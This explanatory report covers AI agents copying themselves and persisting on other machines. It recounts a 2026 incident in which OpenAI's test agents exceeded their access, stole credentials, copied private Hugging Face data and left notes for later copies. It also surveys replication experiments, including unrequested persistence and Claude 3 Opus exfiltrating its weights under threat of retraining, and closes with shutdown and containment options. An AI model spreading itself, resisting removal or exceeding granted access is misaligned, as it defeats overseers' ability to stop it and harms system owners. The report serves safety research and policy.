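The other reading is that the incident stayed contained because OpenAI still held the model weights and the machines they ran on. The agents had programs on other companies' servers, but the models directing those programs ran at OpenAI, which could switch them off. The harm also seems to have been limited. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, although they did copy private data, which can't be undone.

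OpenAI controlled the machines throughout, but that was not enough by itself. It let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June and did not stop the runs for good until three weeks later. By then the agents had administrator control of a cluster that supported the virtual machines they worked in. Wijk and colleagues found that in the week they studied, the agents rarely seemed interested in deceiving people, as opposed to automated checks. Agents that did want to stay hidden could have used the same access to interfere with monitoring, and OpenAI might then have taken much longer to notice them.

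The two readings are compatible because they explain different parts of the incident. Notes and stolen keys help explain why it grew and why a later model could continue it. OpenAI could end the activity once it decided to because it held the weights and machines. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In this incident, though, the agents never had to keep themselves running against opposition. Both times they regained access, on 8 and 19 July, they were in runs that OpenAI had started.

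## What have tests of autonomous replication found about persistence?

OpenAI kept launching new agents throughout the 2026 incident, so nobody learned how long the agents could have lasted without new launches. Laboratory tests could help answer this because researchers control what the agents start with and what they have to survive. Since 2025, at least six groups have published relevant tests, and agents have become much better at installing working copies of a model on other machines. There is far less evidence on whether the copies would stay there, mainly because most of the groups stopped testing once a copy worked.

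### Persistence as a skill of its own

RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark by Black and colleagues, divides replication into four domains: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, installing a model on new hardware, and persisting there. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families.

This score was generous, because it measured the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. Allowing ten attempts may be realistic for installing software, where a failure often only wastes time. It is less realistic for staying hidden from a defender, because the model may not get another attempt after its first failure.

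RepliBench also scored each skill separately. A model with a 50% chance of passing each of the four domains would pass all four only about 6% of the time, again assuming independence. RepliBench is now mostly of historical interest, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far behind current models. Bengio and colleagues based their cautious judgement of February 2026 partly on models of that generation.

In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) went further in separating persistence from copying by rating each on its own scale from 0 to 5. At persistence level 0, a program ends with the process that started it. At level 1, it continues in the background, and at level 2, the computer relaunches it on a schedule. Levels 3 to 5 involve progressively deeper parts of the system, ending with the hardware.

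Eight models attempted five tasks each. Three tasks required no persistence: copying a program within one folder, starting a new process, and copying a program to a neighbouring container. The other two required a background process and a scheduled relaunch. The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5) passed every task, so at least three could arrange a scheduled relaunch when asked.

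The highest persistence level any model reached was 2, which was also the highest level tested. Raizada and colleagues left out higher levels partly because many of the more dangerous forms of persistence require an agent to obtain computing power, and therefore money, which is hard to simulate. Copying was also easy because the files were small. Each container had about one gigabyte of disk space, enough for an agent's code but far too little for the weights of a large model.

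Nobody in the test tried to remove the programs. A second container recorded what the agent did but did not intervene. The levels therefore describe the kind of technique an agent used, not how long that technique would last. For example, a scheduled relaunch might keep working for years on a neglected server, but only for minutes if the server's owner checks the schedule.

The overall score is even less informative about persistence, because it also rewards speed, low resource use and avoiding detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two of the five tasks and tied for first place, while Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five and came last.

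### Copying a whole model to a vulnerable machine

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether agents could break into a machine and install a complete working model on it. Each agent started on one machine with model weights and a prompt to copy the model and its harness to a second machine. The second machine had suitable hardware, one deliberate weakness, no defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. Palisade counted a run as successful if the new copy answered a request.

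| Model | Released | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate for Opus 4.6 to 73% and the rate for GPT-5.4 to 15%.

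The rise from 6% to 81% came mostly from improvements in transferring the weights and getting the model working, rather than in breaking in. Opus 4 gained full control of the second machine in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but then failed to get the model working. Opus 4.6 could generally do both. Setting up a large model on an unfamiliar machine is ordinary engineering work, and models will probably keep getting better at it whether or not anyone trains them to replicate.

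None of the Claude or GPT models copied itself. Their developers keep the weights private, so the models installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, instead. Some of the Qwen models in the study copied their own weights. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, produced a working replica in 16 of 48 runs without a refusal, using a single graphics processor.

The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Palisade then ended the experiment. In a longer series of tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. Each stage began from a saved copy of an earlier success, so each rate is the chance of making the next copy, not of completing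 the whole chain.

At a 9% success rate, a copy needs about 11 attempts on average to produce one successor. Palisade found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts took as long and the copy could find enough equally vulnerable machines, it would have to last roughly six to eleven hours to replace itself. This is much shorter than the two weeks intruders typically spend in a network before anyone notices them, so such a copy might not need to survive a restart.

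However, an AI copying itself might be easier to notice than a human intruder. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Palisade replies in part that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models. Those workplaces are also the most likely to have suitable hardware, so the objection is strongest for networks that a large model could not easily use anyway.

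The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks the results might look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Palisade acknowledges that its targets lacked the defences of real systems. It also expects the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. Its agents did not have to find any because the prompt named the target.

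Palisade measured progress by eight milestones, none of which was persistence. Nobody restarted a machine or tried to delete a copy during the tests. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. If a model's weights are public, another agent can still download them after defenders delete every running copy, so this part of persistence requires no effort from the AI.

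### A week on an undefended network

The Palisade chain lasted less than three hours, but *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm driven by an AI model that ran for seven days at a time. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built a network of 33 virtual machines that resembled a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They started a single agent on it and repeated the experiment 15 times.

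The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor, but it had considerable help. Its harness divided each attack into stages, stored what the agent learned and supplied relevant technical guidance. The harness also included ready-made tools for installing a copy, which the team added because the model kept making errors without them. The machines could all reach one another, each had at least one planted weakness, and none was actively defended.

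On average, the worm started copies on 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 62%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, estimated the chance of completing a full attack at about 37% by multiplying the rates at which the worm found a weakness (80%), exploited it (53%) and installed a copy (88%). These rates give every machine equal weight, although the worm made many more attempts on the difficult ones. The results that Guan and colleagues list for each machine add up to 337 successful break-ins from 996 attempts, or 34%. If 88% of those break-ins led to a copy, the success rate per attempt was closer to 30%.

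The worm spread fairly widely despite these odds because new copies retried machines on which earlier ones had failed. Retrying failed attacks is a different ability from persisting on machines already taken, and nobody tried to take back the machines the worm had.

The worm also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half of the network, whereas Mirai initially doubled every 75 minutes. If the number of agents rose steadily from 1 to about 21 over the week, it averaged about 11, and each agent produced one new copy roughly every four days. Defenders who removed copies faster than that could probably have made the population shrink. This estimate is rough, because the worm was running out of easy targets and might have spread faster on a larger network. But it suggests that surviving restarts could matter a lot to a worm like this one.

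Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no features for surviving removal. In two runs, the agent added one anyway. In one, it set the machine to restart the copy if it stopped. In the other, it scheduled regular relaunches, and the copy reappeared after its original process had ended. The instructions did not ask for these features, and adding them did not count towards success. Guan and colleagues think the agent inferred that they would serve its general aim of keeping a copy running.

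These techniques are no more advanced than the ones that models in the SOCK tests used on request, but this agent chose them itself. Developers therefore cannot assume that an agent will do without persistence just because its instructions leave it out. Two cases are weak evidence of how often this happens, though, and the team removed the additions when they appeared, so nobody knows how long the copies would have lasted. The agent had also been told to spread, which gave it an obvious reason to keep its copies running.

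The study also tested eviction by accident. In one run, the team mistakenly packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The agents found the passwords, shared them and spread quickly. At 80 hours the team stopped the agents by hand but missed one. The remaining agent still had the passwords, passed them on to new copies and took over much of the network a second time.

The team had overlooked the remaining agent, which had not hidden or resisted, and the passwords still worked. OpenAI's responders had a similar problem when agents used a stolen signing key that nobody had replaced. Changing the passwords would not have removed the last agent, but it would have made the second wave much slower. Guan and colleagues left this run out of their main results.

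The 62% figure overstates how independent the copies were. Guan and colleagues designed the worm so that copies on machines with graphics processors could run the model for the others, and removing any single machine would not stop the worm. But in the 15 main runs, the team supplied the computing power from a pool of processors outside the network. The copies reached this pool through the first infected machine, so cutting off that machine would presumably have stopped them all.

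In a separate test, the agent tried to install its own working model on machines with graphics processors. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, but the team had given it administrator access to those machines. The experiments therefore show that the worm could find and infect vulnerable machines and could often set up new computing power for itself, but they do not show a population doing both without outside support.

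### Notes for later copies

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examined whether models small enough to run without expensive hardware could spread across cheap household devices. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reports that a model with 9 billion parameters could set up a running AI model on eight of nine types of hardware.

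*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two further experiments. In one, the researchers divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together the boxes could run it slowly.

Dividing a model this way lets it run on cheap devices but may make each copy more fragile. Unless other devices hold spare pieces, losing any one of the 15 would stop the model. If each device had a 1% chance of going offline on a given day, the group would have a 14% chance of losing at least one. Besides being able to spread, a system like this would need spare devices or a quick way to replace missing ones.

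In the other experiment, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but did not finish the task. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

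The result most relevant to persistence comes from small models that left notes for later copies of themselves. Their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, which directly measures how much persistence across sessions can help. OpenAI's agents also left each other notes, but their access and numbers were changing at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the notes helped.

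An increase of this size could determine whether a population survives. Suppose each copy gets two attempts at setting up another before somebody removes it, and nothing else can go wrong. With a 45% success rate, each copy leaves 0.9 successors on average and the population shrinks, while at 84% each leaves about 1.7 and the population grows. In practice the other steps can fail too, and 84% was the best result among the later generations. The notes must also survive, either because some copy runs long enough to pass them on or because they are stored where defenders have not looked.

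Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, was unconvinced by the experiments. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own testing software launched the agents, that the instructions explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He said the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate what the headline claimed. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reports that the tests left out some security steps.

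Kurtzer is right that the trials do not show an AI breaking into secure devices or deciding to spread. Zhou and Freeman, however, make a weaker claim. They call their evaluations simplified and say that small models "may be months away" from replicating on commercial devices. Testing on devices with no login is also less artificial than it sounds, since Mirai infected hundreds of thousands of devices by trying factory passwords. But a device with no login is still easier to enter than one with a weak password.

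The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records a criticism more relevant to persistence, that the model controlling the worm ran outside the infected devices. Like VPNFilter, such a worm could survive every restart of those devices and still become useless if somebody cut its connection to the model.

### Would agents copy themselves without being told to?

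Most of these experiments measured only ability, because the researchers told the agents to replicate.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to measure how inclined models are to replicate without explicit instruction. They put each of 21 models in charge of an online service on a computing cluster, where the agent could add copies of itself. In one scenario, the agent had to keep the service fast as demand rose. In the other, it had to keep a service running under threat of termination. Each model had ten trials in each scenario.

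More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to replicate excessively. In the first scenario, Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct made more copies than the task required in all ten trials, averaging 6.6 new copies per trial. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged two and never exceeded the requirement. Both models completed the task every time, so success rates alone would not have shown this difference.

The agents in the first scenario made too many copies, but this was not much like escaping, because they used the cluster's ordinary function for expanding a service and all of the copies stayed inside a system they had permission to manage. Zhang and colleagues counted the copies but did not test whether they would outlast an attempt to remove them. An operator could reasonably worry about the wasted computing power without concluding that the agents were trying to survive.

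The threat of termination had mixed effects. In a variant of the first scenario, Zhang and colleagues gave four models conflicting instructions that included a threat of shutdown, and none replicated more often. Replications by OpenAI's o4-mini fell from nine in ten trials to three, and those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from ten to none. Across all their experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues conclude that pressure to survive may trigger aggressive replication. One model, Qwen3-32b, scored above 0.7 on their 0-to-1 risk scale in both scenarios. The effect probably depends on the model and on whether the instructions make copying look like a way to avoid shutdown or a reason to be shut down.

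Models can also become better at replicating without showing any inclination to do it. Palisade summarises results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Models' success rate on the institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations.

Other experiments have produced such attempts by giving a model a specific reason. In a 2024 study, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In an August 2026 experiment, Claude agents with conflicting goals used self-replicating malware against each other. Such malware need not contain a copy of the model, so using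 it as a weapon is different from trying to preserve oneself. But the experiment suggests that conflict with another agent can be enough to make self-spreading programs seem useful to a model.

Models sometimes refuse to replicate when told to. In Palisade's tests, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40. Such refusals are not very dependable. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused to make the first copy 62% of the time, the second 0% of the time, and the third 78% of the time, with a different target at each stage. Anyone who has an open-weight model can also train it to remove its refusals.

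These results suggest that models seldom try to replicate as an end in itself but may do so when it serves another goal. The two unrequested cases in the Toronto-led study fit this pattern. For an AI system acting on its own initiative, the pattern may matter more than any of the success rates, though it matters little for a worm that a person releases on purpose.

### Survival against people who respond

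The studies differ in what they asked of the agents and how much help they gave, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

| Study | Task | Help or simplification | Main result | Evidence on persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench (2025) | Separate tasks in four domains | Ten attempts at each task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task families | One of the four domains |
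| Raizada and colleagues | Copy a small program or keep it running | Direct access to the machine | Eight models passed 26 of 40 attempts | Up to a scheduled relaunch, with no attempt at removal |
| Zhang and colleagues | Keep an online service working | Permission to expand the service | More than half of 21 models tended to replicate excessively | None; the study counted copies |
| Palisade | Break into a machine and install a model | A named target with one weakness and no defences | Claude models rose from 6% to 81% | None; runs ended with a working copy |
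| Guan and colleagues | Spread through 33 machines | A specialised harness and outside computing power | Copies on 62% of machines after a week | Two unrequested cases and one incomplete cleanup |
| Zhou and Freeman | Spread to eight simulated devices | Open access and an instruction to spread | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials | The benefit of notes for later copies |

None of these results shows how long a population of copies would last while defenders were looking for it. The seven-day runs come closest, but nobody defended the network. The tests estimate β, the rate of spread in the epidemic model, under easy conditions, but they provide almost no information about δ, the rate of removal, because it was zero most of the time.

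A single measurement of δ would not be enough either, because agents and defenders adapt to each other. After finding the first copy, defenders can search for others like it and fix the weakness it used. A trial that ends when the first copy works does not measure this adaptation.

To survive for long, a copy also needs computing power that nobody takes away. The Palisade and Toronto tests provided suitable machines, and SOCK did not include buying them. In a real attempt, a copy on a stolen server would slow down the owner's work or increase the electricity bill, and a copy on a rented server would have to keep paying for it. Bengio and colleagues counted the identity checks for renting cloud computers as an obstacle. More capable models may now be able to pass these checks, but the later replication tests did not examine this.

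None of these tests had a leading private model move its own weights onto somebody else's hardware and stay there. The Claude and GPT models in Palisade's tests installed a smaller model, and the worm in the Toronto-led study could fit on one processor. A population of small models might be hard to remove but unable to outwit its opponents. A stronger model would be better at evading them, but far fewer machines could run it.

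The results could overstate or understate how well agents would do outside the laboratory. Real networks have defences that the test networks lacked, so current agents might do much worse there. But the models tested were weaker than today's best, and Guan and colleagues left out concealment to avoid helping attackers. They withheld parts of their method for the same reason. A realistic test of long-term survival would require building a worm that is good at resisting removal, which is dangerous. Responsible researchers therefore have good reason not to run such a test, so some of the most important evidence about persistence may remain unavailable.

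## Where could a persistent AI still be switched off?

Even without a realistic test of long-term survival, we know that a copy of an AI needs a model, a computer and electricity, and that it stops if somebody takes one of these away. Who could do that, and how quickly, depends mostly on where the model runs. The speeds in this table are rough estimates, counted from the moment someone identifies the system.

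| What the system runs on | Who could stop it | How fast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that a company hosts | The company | Seconds to hours | Cutting off legitimate agents by mistake |
| Data-centre hardware | The hardware's owner, a cloud company or the police | Minutes to weeks | Interrupting other work on the same machines |
| Many cheap devices | Device owners, manufacturers and internet providers, acting together | Months to years | Cleaning or replacing a huge number of devices |

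### An agent that calls a hosted model

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, is a harness that sends each request to a model elsewhere, usually hosted by an AI company. One OpenClaw agent differs from another only in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that describe its personality and aims.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, an Alignment Forum post from the same period, describes how such an agent could spread without moving any weights. The agent would copy its text files to another server, download the public harness and start it there. An owner might ask for a copy, give the agent a cloud login and find the copy running the next morning. This is harmless while the owner is in charge. The post focuses on copies whose owners have stopped paying attention, or that run outside anyone's control.

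The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much as an agent's text files, so copying an agent is far easier than copying a model. Under the stricter definitions, copying an agent isn't self-replication, because the weights stay where they are.

It also leaves the agent dependent on the model's provider for every step it takes. A provider that recognises the agent can close its account almost immediately. Recognising it is harder, because an agent that does nothing conspicuous looks like any other web application that calls a language model. Banning everything that resembles OpenClaw would also affect many people who had done nothing wrong, because OpenClaw was already the most popular software project on GitHub when the post appeared.

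A banned agent may be able to move to another model, since its text files work with any sufficiently capable one. If one provider closes its account, the agent can open one with a competitor, so providers would need to warn each other. It could also switch to an open-weight model. When the post appeared, only the most advanced models could run an agent for long periods, which gave a few companies strong control over all such agents. That control has since weakened. In October, the open-weight GLM-5.2 completed Anthropic's worm test. It needs much more powerful hardware than a household device, so an agent that falls back on a model like this still needs someone's servers.

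The company hosting the agent's own server can also shut it down. This works well if the agent is on the open web with an ordinary host, and less well if it hides or runs on a distributed network with no single operator. One project advertised a peer-to-peer agent-hosting service that would have no "centralized gatekeepers". According to the post, that project is probably a scam, but a working equivalent could plausibly appear within about a year.

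Another way to stop an agent is to cut off its money. Banks can cancel a credit card fairly easily, but agents might move between cryptocurrencies faster than anyone could shut those currencies down. Copies that divide the money among themselves are also harder to stop as a group. In the comments on *Personality Self-Replicators*, one reader imagines an agent that can afford 500 million tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. It could give them all to one copy or give a hundred copies 5 million each. If someone emptied the wallet of one of the hundred, the other 99 could continue.

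According to the post, shutting down a persistent AI could range from simple to very difficult. Its hardest case is an agent that runs an open-weight model on hosting that nobody controls. If the agent instead depends on a hosted model, a small number of companies can stop it, provided they can find it and are willing to cooperate.

### A large model on data-centre hardware

The largest models are hard to hide because they need a lot of hardware. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 5 terabytes. A standard server with eight Nvidia H100 processors has 640 gigabytes of processor memory, so one working copy would need at least eight of these servers.

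If the model's developer owns the servers, it can switch them off, as OpenAI eventually did in July. If another company owns them, it can do the same once it notices that someone is using its machines. A cloud company can close a customer's account. All of these are quick once the right person knows what is running, and the main downside is interrupted work.

Renting also leaves payment records. If each processor rents for two dollars an hour, the 64 processors in eight servers cost $128 an hour, or about $1.1 million a year. A system would have to earn or steal that much for every copy it kept running continuously.

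AI safety researchers disagree about whether the world could deny a rogue system this kind of hardware. Those who think this is possible accept that crimes such as online fraud are hard to prevent, but argue that it would be much easier to stop the system from paying for computing. A system also becomes easier to notice as it grows, because more copies doing more work leave more evidence. Governments could help by tracking shipments of high-end chips, keeping inventories of them and requiring features that report a chip's location.

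Others reply that a very large number of suitable processors are already in use worldwide and that nobody tracks them. Some companies rent out powerful servers with little or no check on customers' identities. A system that failed an identity check could pay people to buy hardware for it or to set up a company that looked like an ordinary AI start-up. If some countries imposed strict rules, it could look for suppliers in others. It might also divide itself into dozens of groups with different suppliers and security arrangements, so that finding one would not lead investigators to the rest.

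These positions are closer than they first appear. The sceptics mostly accept that governments and companies could keep rogue copies off the great majority of processors, and that this would become easier as controls improved. They doubt only that anyone could find the last few groups. On present evidence, they are probably right. But for most kinds of harm, the system's scale matters more than whether every copy can be found. Defenders have the advantage in scale, because a rogue system with a few hundred processors would be competing with companies that have hundreds of thousands.

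Denying hardware to a rogue copy is easier if the model is large, because few suppliers can provide eight linked servers, and they have reason to know their larger customers. Many more suppliers can provide a single server. If developers find ways to make smaller models as capable as today's largest, denying hardware will become harder even if nothing else changes.

### A small model on many cheap devices

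Anyone can download a small open-weight model and run it without a data centre or a provider, so no company decides where it runs. Zhou and Freeman warn that if such a model could spread across household devices, there would be "no centralized point to shut off". They expect it to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. The copies could carry the weights with them or download them again from a public site. If they relied on downloads, the site could block them, which would give defenders a central point of control, at least until the copies found another site with the same files.

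Replicators of this kind do not exist yet. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and describe their results on unprotected simulated devices as an upper bound.

The hardware is also very limited. Saxton reports that the model they divided among 15 television boxes ran at 0.39 tokens a second. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, which an agent working on a hard problem could easily use in one attempt.

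A smaller model runs faster but makes more mistakes. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house. It wrote about 13 tokens a second while the computer carried on with its normal job. It followed simple rules, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices when he asked it to. A version with 4 billion parameters would have left too little memory for the computer's usual work. Saxton tested only six prompts in one evening, but the results suggest that a replicator small enough to go unnoticed on such a device may be too unreliable to spread, while a better one may disrupt the device enough for its owner to notice.

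If a replicator did spread, the doubling time would determine how hard defenders had to work. Suppose the number of infected devices doubles every three days. It then grows by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, each day. To hold the number steady, defenders must remove a share r of the devices every day such that

1.26 × (1 − r) = 1

This gives r = 1 − 1/1.26, or about 21%. The doubling time already reflects restarts and ordinary cleanups, so defenders would have to remove this 21% on top of those losses. Removing less would slow the spread without stopping it. The table starts with 1,000 infected devices and assumes that the replicator never runs out of new devices to infect.

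| Further removal each day | Infected devices after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | About 1,000,000 |
| 10% | About 43,000 |
| 21% | About 870 |
| 30% | About 23 |

Past cleanups have been much slower than 21% a day. Conficker infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, or about 0.13% a day, though there was little urgency because the worm was no longer receiving commands. Mirai infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5% in about five months, an average of just under 3% a day. The actual removal rate must have been higher, because new infections were still arriving.

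Making devices harder to infect may therefore be more practical than cleaning them. If better security slowed the doubling time from three days to nine, defenders would need to remove only about 7% of infections a day. Without having to find every infected machine, manufacturers could close insecure connections with an update, and internet providers could block the traffic that the replicator used to reach new devices. But many cheap devices never receive updates, and their makers may have no reason to pay for any.

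Slow growth would also give defenders time. A replicator that started on one device and doubled every three days would need about 48 days to reach the 65,000 devices that Mirai infected in its first 20 hours. Defenders could do a lot in seven weeks, but only if they noticed the replicator early, when it would be harder to detect because it was on few devices.

No single organisation would be responsible for this. Reid and colleagues classify systems of agents by who governs them. In their most difficult category, persistent agents operate through public infrastructure with no central authority, and the possible controls depend on shared rules and collective action. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic recommends making systems harder to infect, but also preparing for "a world where they are here to stay". That advice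 is reasonable given the removal figures, because getting the number to zero would be very hard, while keeping it small would be much easier.

### What emergency planners propose

Published emergency plans mostly concern systems much more dangerous than a worm on television boxes, and they show how little governments and companies have agreed on in advance. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are. They also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

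They recommend that developers write down when and how to escalate an incident and practise doing it, and that governments track computing resources and consider mandatory incident reporting. They warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue, so a threshold agreed beforehand could have made a difference.

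*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would then coordinate an emergency containment if one was needed. The deadline would not help with an escape that nobody had noticed. But the proposal defines an incident broadly, as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's case that its system poses no threat to national security. If OpenAI had claimed that its test agents could not reach the internet, then under this rule it would have had to report their access in late May, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

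Governments would also need to know what they were dealing with, because nobody can ask a provider to switch off a model without knowing whose it is. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, with no known motive. Working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need. OpenAI also took a week to trace the Hugging Face breach to its own agents.

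*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into two stages. Containment stops the system from operating freely by denying it what it depends on, such as data centres, networks and power. Neutralisation then removes the threat before anyone restores those services. A contained system may still exist, perhaps as dormant copies on scattered devices, so restoring services too early could let it start operating freely again. This has happened with malware. Police in eight countries acted together against the malware network Emotet in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

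Gruetzemacher also distinguishes AI systems that deliberately resist control from accidents, such as agents that interact too quickly for people to oversee. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. He thinks organisations could install these now with fairly little political difficulty. Against a system that resists, he proposes escalating by stages, from isolating particular machines to shutting down whole networks. The last stage includes shutting down power and industrial production, which would do catastrophic damage but is meant to prevent human extinction. Losing power could directly affect life-support equipment, and losing digital systems could make supply chains collapse.

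Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three even more drastic measures against an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. The United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody can know how well this would work without trying it. Buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres, which might be the main targets, may be especially well shielded. The attack could also destroy the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other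 nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a war.

Another option is to shut down the internet by interfering with the systems that direct its traffic or by physically disconnecting key equipment. Vermeer thinks this could slow an AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but would severely disrupt essential services. The shutdown would probably also be incomplete, because the internet has so many alternative routes. An agent that called a hosted model over the internet would stop at its next request, but a model on a stolen server could keep working offline. Both would still have their files when the internet came back, which is why Gruetzemacher insists on neutralising the AI before recovery begins.

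The remaining option is to release specialised AI tools that hunt for the rogue system or compete with it. These would be more targeted, but they do not yet exist in any proven form. Vermeer warns that people could lose control of these tools too.

He concludes that existing technical measures are unlikely to provide a reliable solution, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing such a situation is most important. His pessimism applies only to an extreme case. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, but says they are probably critical to an overall strategy. Those measures might be enough to stop a rogue system with a few hundred processors in known buildings.

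Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about preparation. If hospitals, food supplies and power grids could cope better with a shutdown, it would do less damage, and leaders would be more willing to order one. He also proposes giving people physical controls that can quickly shut down energy infrastructure and that no AI can override. Measures like these could make it possible to regain control when it would otherwise be impossible, though doing so would still be extremely damaging. They would also be useful in other emergencies, so governments could justify some of them without agreeing on how likely a rogue AI is.

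### Is "hard to remove" the same as loss of control?

Suppose a slow replicator has spread to a million television boxes and does nothing except copy itself. Nobody controls it, and cleaning every box would be extremely costly. It therefore fits the wording of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which does not mention harm. Gruetzemacher uses the same definition but takes it to cover only catastrophic or existential risks, so he would presumably exclude this replicator.

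Other reports explicitly include harm in their criteria. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a severity scale on which level 5 requires both ineffective corrective measures and harm at scale. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at a minimum of dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A replicator that only slowed down people's televisions would fall far below that threshold.

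It seems more useful to ask whether people can limit what the system does than whether they can delete every copy. At the speed Anthropic measured, a million boxes in groups of 15 would produce about 26,000 tokens a second in total, split into 67,000 separate streams that each take over two seconds to produce a token. A small number of data-centre processors could probably match that total without splitting it into so many slow streams. A system running on the million boxes would be very hard to remove but would have little ability to plan or outwit anyone.

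A weak replicator could still do damage without being clever. Mirai's attacks on websites required no intelligence from the infected devices. *Personality Self-Replicators* expects agents that spread as text files to cause scams, spam and wasted computing power, and compares them to computer viruses. Viruses don't threaten civilisation, but people lose money, time and trust because of them. By that standard, a weak replicator would be a lasting public nuisance that defenders could tolerate, much as they tolerate Mozi.

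A replicator that is only a nuisance at first may become more capable, however. Unlike abandoned malware, it could upgrade whenever someone published a better model that ran on the same devices. Copies may also change as they spread. If some are better at avoiding removal, they will leave more successors, and a removal rate that was once high enough may become too low.

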